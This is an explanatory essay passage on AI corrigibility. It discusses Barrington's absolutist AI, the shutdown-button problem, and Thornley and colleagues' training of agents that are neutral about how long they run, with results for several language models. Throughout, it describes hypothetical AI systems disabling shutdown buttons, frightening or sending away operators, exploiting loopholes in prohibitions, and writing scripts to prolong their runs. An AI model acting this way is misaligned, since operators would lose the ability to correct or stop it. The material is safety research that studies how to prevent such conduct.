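Unlike the number of paperclips, which doesn't depend on what anyone says, what counts as obedience depends on what the speaker meant and on who is entitled to give orders, and the AI can influence both. An AI that wanted only to carry out as many orders as possible could persuade its operators to ask for easy things. Developers would have to teach it to obey without trying to influence the orders, which is harder to specify than "do as you are told". This is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't rule out training a fairly obedient AI.

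### Prohibitions that nothing outweighs

Developers could let an AI pursue its goals in most respects but forbid certain acts, however much good those acts might do. The philosopher Mitchell Barrington (2023) proposes this in *Absolutist AI*. He argues that if an AI wants to kill millions of innocent people, it may be right that this would be for the best, but its developers are far more likely to have got its goals wrong, so they lose little by forbidding the act.

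Barrington's AI first compares actions by how badly they would violate its duties, and considers their other effects only to break ties. Almost every action, even driving to the supermarket, carries some risk of killing someone, so the AI rounds the expected violation. Suppose each killing counts as −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1% chance of killing one person comes to −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the AI may take that risk for a good enough reason. A 1% chance of killing a thousand people comes to −10, and the AI won't take that risk if another action violates no duty.

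After taking a hundred independent 1% risks of killing somebody, the AI would have about a 63% chance of having done so. Barrington suggests that the AI should round more finely once it has taken some risk.

He shows with an example that such an agent doesn't maximise expected utility. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers holds a bullet. If the bullet is in the chamber about to fire, many other people will die unless he shoots. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but he may take a 1% risk of killing one person. He wouldn't shoot if he knew the bullet was next, because his duty would forbid it, or if he knew it wasn't, because he would have no reason to. But he doesn't know, so he should pull the trigger for the chance of saving the others. An expected utility maximiser that would refuse in either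 case would also refuse when it didn't know which case it was in.

Barrington argues that this isn't irrational, because an absolutist doesn't judge actions only by their outcomes. But if Amber offered to open the revolver and show Ronnie where the bullet was, he would rather she didn't. Once he knew, he wouldn't shoot in either case, and he would lose his chance to save the others. An AI with such preferences could have a reason not to find out whether its actions were dangerous, so its makers would need to give it a further duty to investigate.

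Barrington describes two ways to train the AI. Developers could punish it for taking forbidden risks even when they turn out well. For example, they would punish it for prescribing a painkiller that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovers. Or they could train two modules, one that proposes valuable actions and another that vetoes those with unacceptable risks. Either way, he argues, training won't push the AI towards maximising expected value, because ignoring its duties would earn it less reward.

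He is right that the reward needn't favour an expected utility maximiser. But the same reward encourages the proposing module to find harmful actions that the vetoing module doesn't recognise. Barrington concedes that the AI will look for loopholes. If its makers forbid it to kill, for example, it might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about training away bad behaviour in general, which he expects to remove only the behaviour that people can detect.

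### The shutdown button

Yudkowsky calls corrigibility unnatural because he thinks it conflicts with how anything good at achieving outcomes works. The standard example is a button that shuts an AI down. Suppose the AI assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to being off, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will press the button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it can disable the button and doing so reduces its utility by 1, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its operators.

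The obvious fix is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button. If finishing its task is worth 10 to the AI and shutting down is worth 12, it will try to get its operators to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If shutting down is worth exactly 10, the AI is indifferent. But if it then finds a better way to do its task, worth 11, it again prefers to keep the button from working. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) describes a proposal to add a correction that keeps the two values equal at all times. Barrington considers this balance nearly impossible to achieve. Even if developers managed it, an indifferent AI would have no reason to repair the button if it broke.

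Another proposal, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to make the AI uncertain about what people want. It would then treat a press of the shutdown button as evidence that shutting down is best, and comply. Yudkowsky objects that once the AI has learned everything it can about what people want, a press gives it no new evidence, and it will ignore the press if it thinks carrying on is better. Developers might instead convince the AI that shutdown is impossible. Barrington warns against deliberately giving a capable AI false beliefs, because it may find evidence against them or act on other false conclusions it draws from them.

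Yudkowsky thinks people see the pattern only by inventing such designs and watching each one fail. But the exercises assume an agent with explicit utilities, and he complained that people then propose an agent that is just as good at reaching outcomes but has no utilities. He doesn't think this helps, because whatever makes the agent good at getting around obstacles will also help it get around its operators.

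Barrington's AI prefers that nobody press the button, but it has a duty not to interfere with the button and another to comply if it is pressed. These duties remove the need to balance utilities, but they must leave no loopholes. For example, an AI that is only forbidden to touch the button might suggest that its operators go away, so that nobody is there to press it.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

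Several theorems give conditions under which agents have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown. According to Cullen and colleagues, all of them assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley, a co-author of that work, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, with preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down.

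The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (7 October 2026) gives the example of an AI that analyses data for an economist. If it shuts down after 50,000 steps, it can deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3. If it shuts down after 100,000 steps, it can deliver one that scores 9 or 7. Thornley's agent prefers 5 to 3 and 9 to 7, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, whatever the scores. Preferring an option here means always choosing it, and having no preference means choosing at random. So the agent should pick a length at random and then do the best work it can in that time.

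In practice, an agent usually affects only the probability of shutdown. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, his agent will never pay to shift probability from one length to another. Suppose an AI is summarising a legal case and can spend some of its time on a script that makes a longer run more likely:

| | Chance of short run | Score if short | Chance of long run | Score if long | Expected score |
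|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 35% | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 75% | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would write the script. Thornley's agent refuses, because the script makes its work worse at either length.

The first version of Cullen and colleagues' work used a stronger condition, under which the agent ignores the probabilities of the different lengths and adds up its expected utility at each. Leaving shutdown alone gives 3 + 9 = 12, and writing the script 1 + 7 = 8. The agent behaves roughly as we might if we were certain that we couldn't change our chance of dying at any moment. It can still take reasonable risks in its work.

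Thornley's proposal addresses only part of corrigibility. If the agent gives up nothing by resisting shutdown, it has no preference about whether to resist and may do so half the time, so Thornley relies on resistance usually requiring it to give something up. The agent might also object to its operators changing its goals while it runs, because it can have preferences between two runs of equal length. If it has harmful goals, it may do a great deal of damage before anyone shuts it down.

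### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

To train such agents, developers put an AI in the same situation many times and reduce its reward for choosing the same length too often. On attempt i, the reward is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score at that length),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of available lengths. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run on its first attempt. If it does its best work on the second attempt, another long run earns 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.95, while a short run earns 0.9^(−0.5) ≈ 1.05. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time. Dividing by the best possible score ensures that good short work earns as much as good long work.

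Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents that collected coins in a single small grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. In each grid, an agent could reach a button that delayed its shutdown, giving it time to collect more coins. The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice between the shorter and longer times before shutdown, which is 0 if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses both equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of coins it collected out of those available in the time it had chosen.

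In the revised results, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality, while those with the new reward scored about 0.75 and 0.77 under two training algorithms. The score is an entropy, and 0.75 corresponds to a split of roughly 79 to 21. The new agents were also 11% and 17% more useful on the unfamiliar grids, though they did worse than the ordinary agents on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the new agents from learning the training grids too exactly.

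This doesn't mean they collected more coins overall. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Cullen and colleagues measured performance relative to the length of the run. In one of their grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. A perfectly neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4. The researchers chose their measure because rewarding the total would teach agents to prefer long runs.

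They also trained language models to choose between described options. The first version reported a neutrality of 0.96 for the model it tested. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options, and had the models reason before answering. They trained four models on 2,048 prompts like the economist's and tested them on 500 others with different kinds of task.

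| Model | Neutrality before training | With ordinary reward | With new reward | Usefulness with new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.798 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.759 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.648 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.880 | 0.993 |

A harder test used choices like the one about the script, which involve probabilities while the training prompts do not. The share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with the new reward than with the ordinary one. When influencing shutdown brought only a small gain in expected score, the share was 17 to 27 points lower.

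These are real effects on a problem the models hadn't trained on, but they are far from a guarantee. Under the theory, an agent should never give anything up to influence shutdown, and training only made these models less likely to do so. The models were also small and were choosing between options in a text. An agent that has worked on a project for days may treat a real threat of shutdown differently.

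### Would a capable agent keep the gaps?

Money pumps wouldn't force the agent to fill the gaps in its preferences, since an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid losses. A better reason to expect gaps to close was that Robert, the hospital administrator, could save more children and more old people by settling on a rate of exchange between them. That reason has less force for Thornley's agent. Under the stronger condition, the agent already trades off its results at different lengths, because it adds them together. The only gap left concerns how likely each length is, and a plan that changes those probabilities is better by the agent's own standards only if it also improves the work.

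The agent even has a reason to preserve its gaps. If it rewrote itself to prefer long runs, the new version would later sacrifice some of its work to avoid shutdown, which would make the results worse at every length. An agent that foresaw this would refuse to make the change, just as it refused to write the script.

Further training is a bigger danger. The ordinary reward reduced what little neutrality all four language models had. Companies want agents that finish long jobs, and an agent often scores better if it has more time. If developers train an agent to be neutral and then reward it for results in the usual way, they may teach it to value having more time again. Cullen and colleagues propose using their reward in the training environments companies would have used anyway, and giving agents clear ways to stop or ask for more time. Developers would then have to accept that an agent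 sometimes stops early when it could have done better by continuing.

Yudkowsky's worry about safety training applies here too. Researchers can test for neutrality in small models that have no way to resist, but they can't safely test whether it lasts in a system that could resist successfully.

### Enough ability for a pivotal act

An AI that understands engineering but knows nothing about people might still design machines to melt the world's GPUs, if people could supply the data and describe the goal without mentioning anyone. It couldn't negotiate a treaty, and it would be little use for the parts of alignment research that concern human wishes. An agent with a short memory would do best on projects that people can divide into short jobs. If a pivotal act depends on reacting to opponents for months, either the operators must keep track of the plan or the AI needs a longer memory.

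The planner for imaginary situations loses none of its ability. But to use it against real opponents, people have to describe those opponents to it, which removes most of the protection that came from limiting it to imaginary situations.

An obedient AI could carry out a pivotal act if ordered to, but strict prohibitions might prevent it from doing so. Suppose machines that melt GPUs would give each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, and Barrington's AI wouldn't ignore that risk. If it had a duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, it would refuse even if everyone would otherwise die. Yudkowsky would accept far greater risks from a pivotal act. The operators could write an exception into the AI's duties, but they would then be relying on it to permit exactly what they intended.

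Thornley's agent keeps nearly all its ability within a run of any given length, but it won't give anything up to keep itself running. The people it is meant to stop would have good reason to shut it down, so its operators would have to defend it. If its goal covers what happens after its shutdown, the agent might also build machines to finish the job then, because this would improve its results at every length. Those machines would make the pivotal act more likely to succeed, but the operators could no longer stop the act by pressing the shutdown button.
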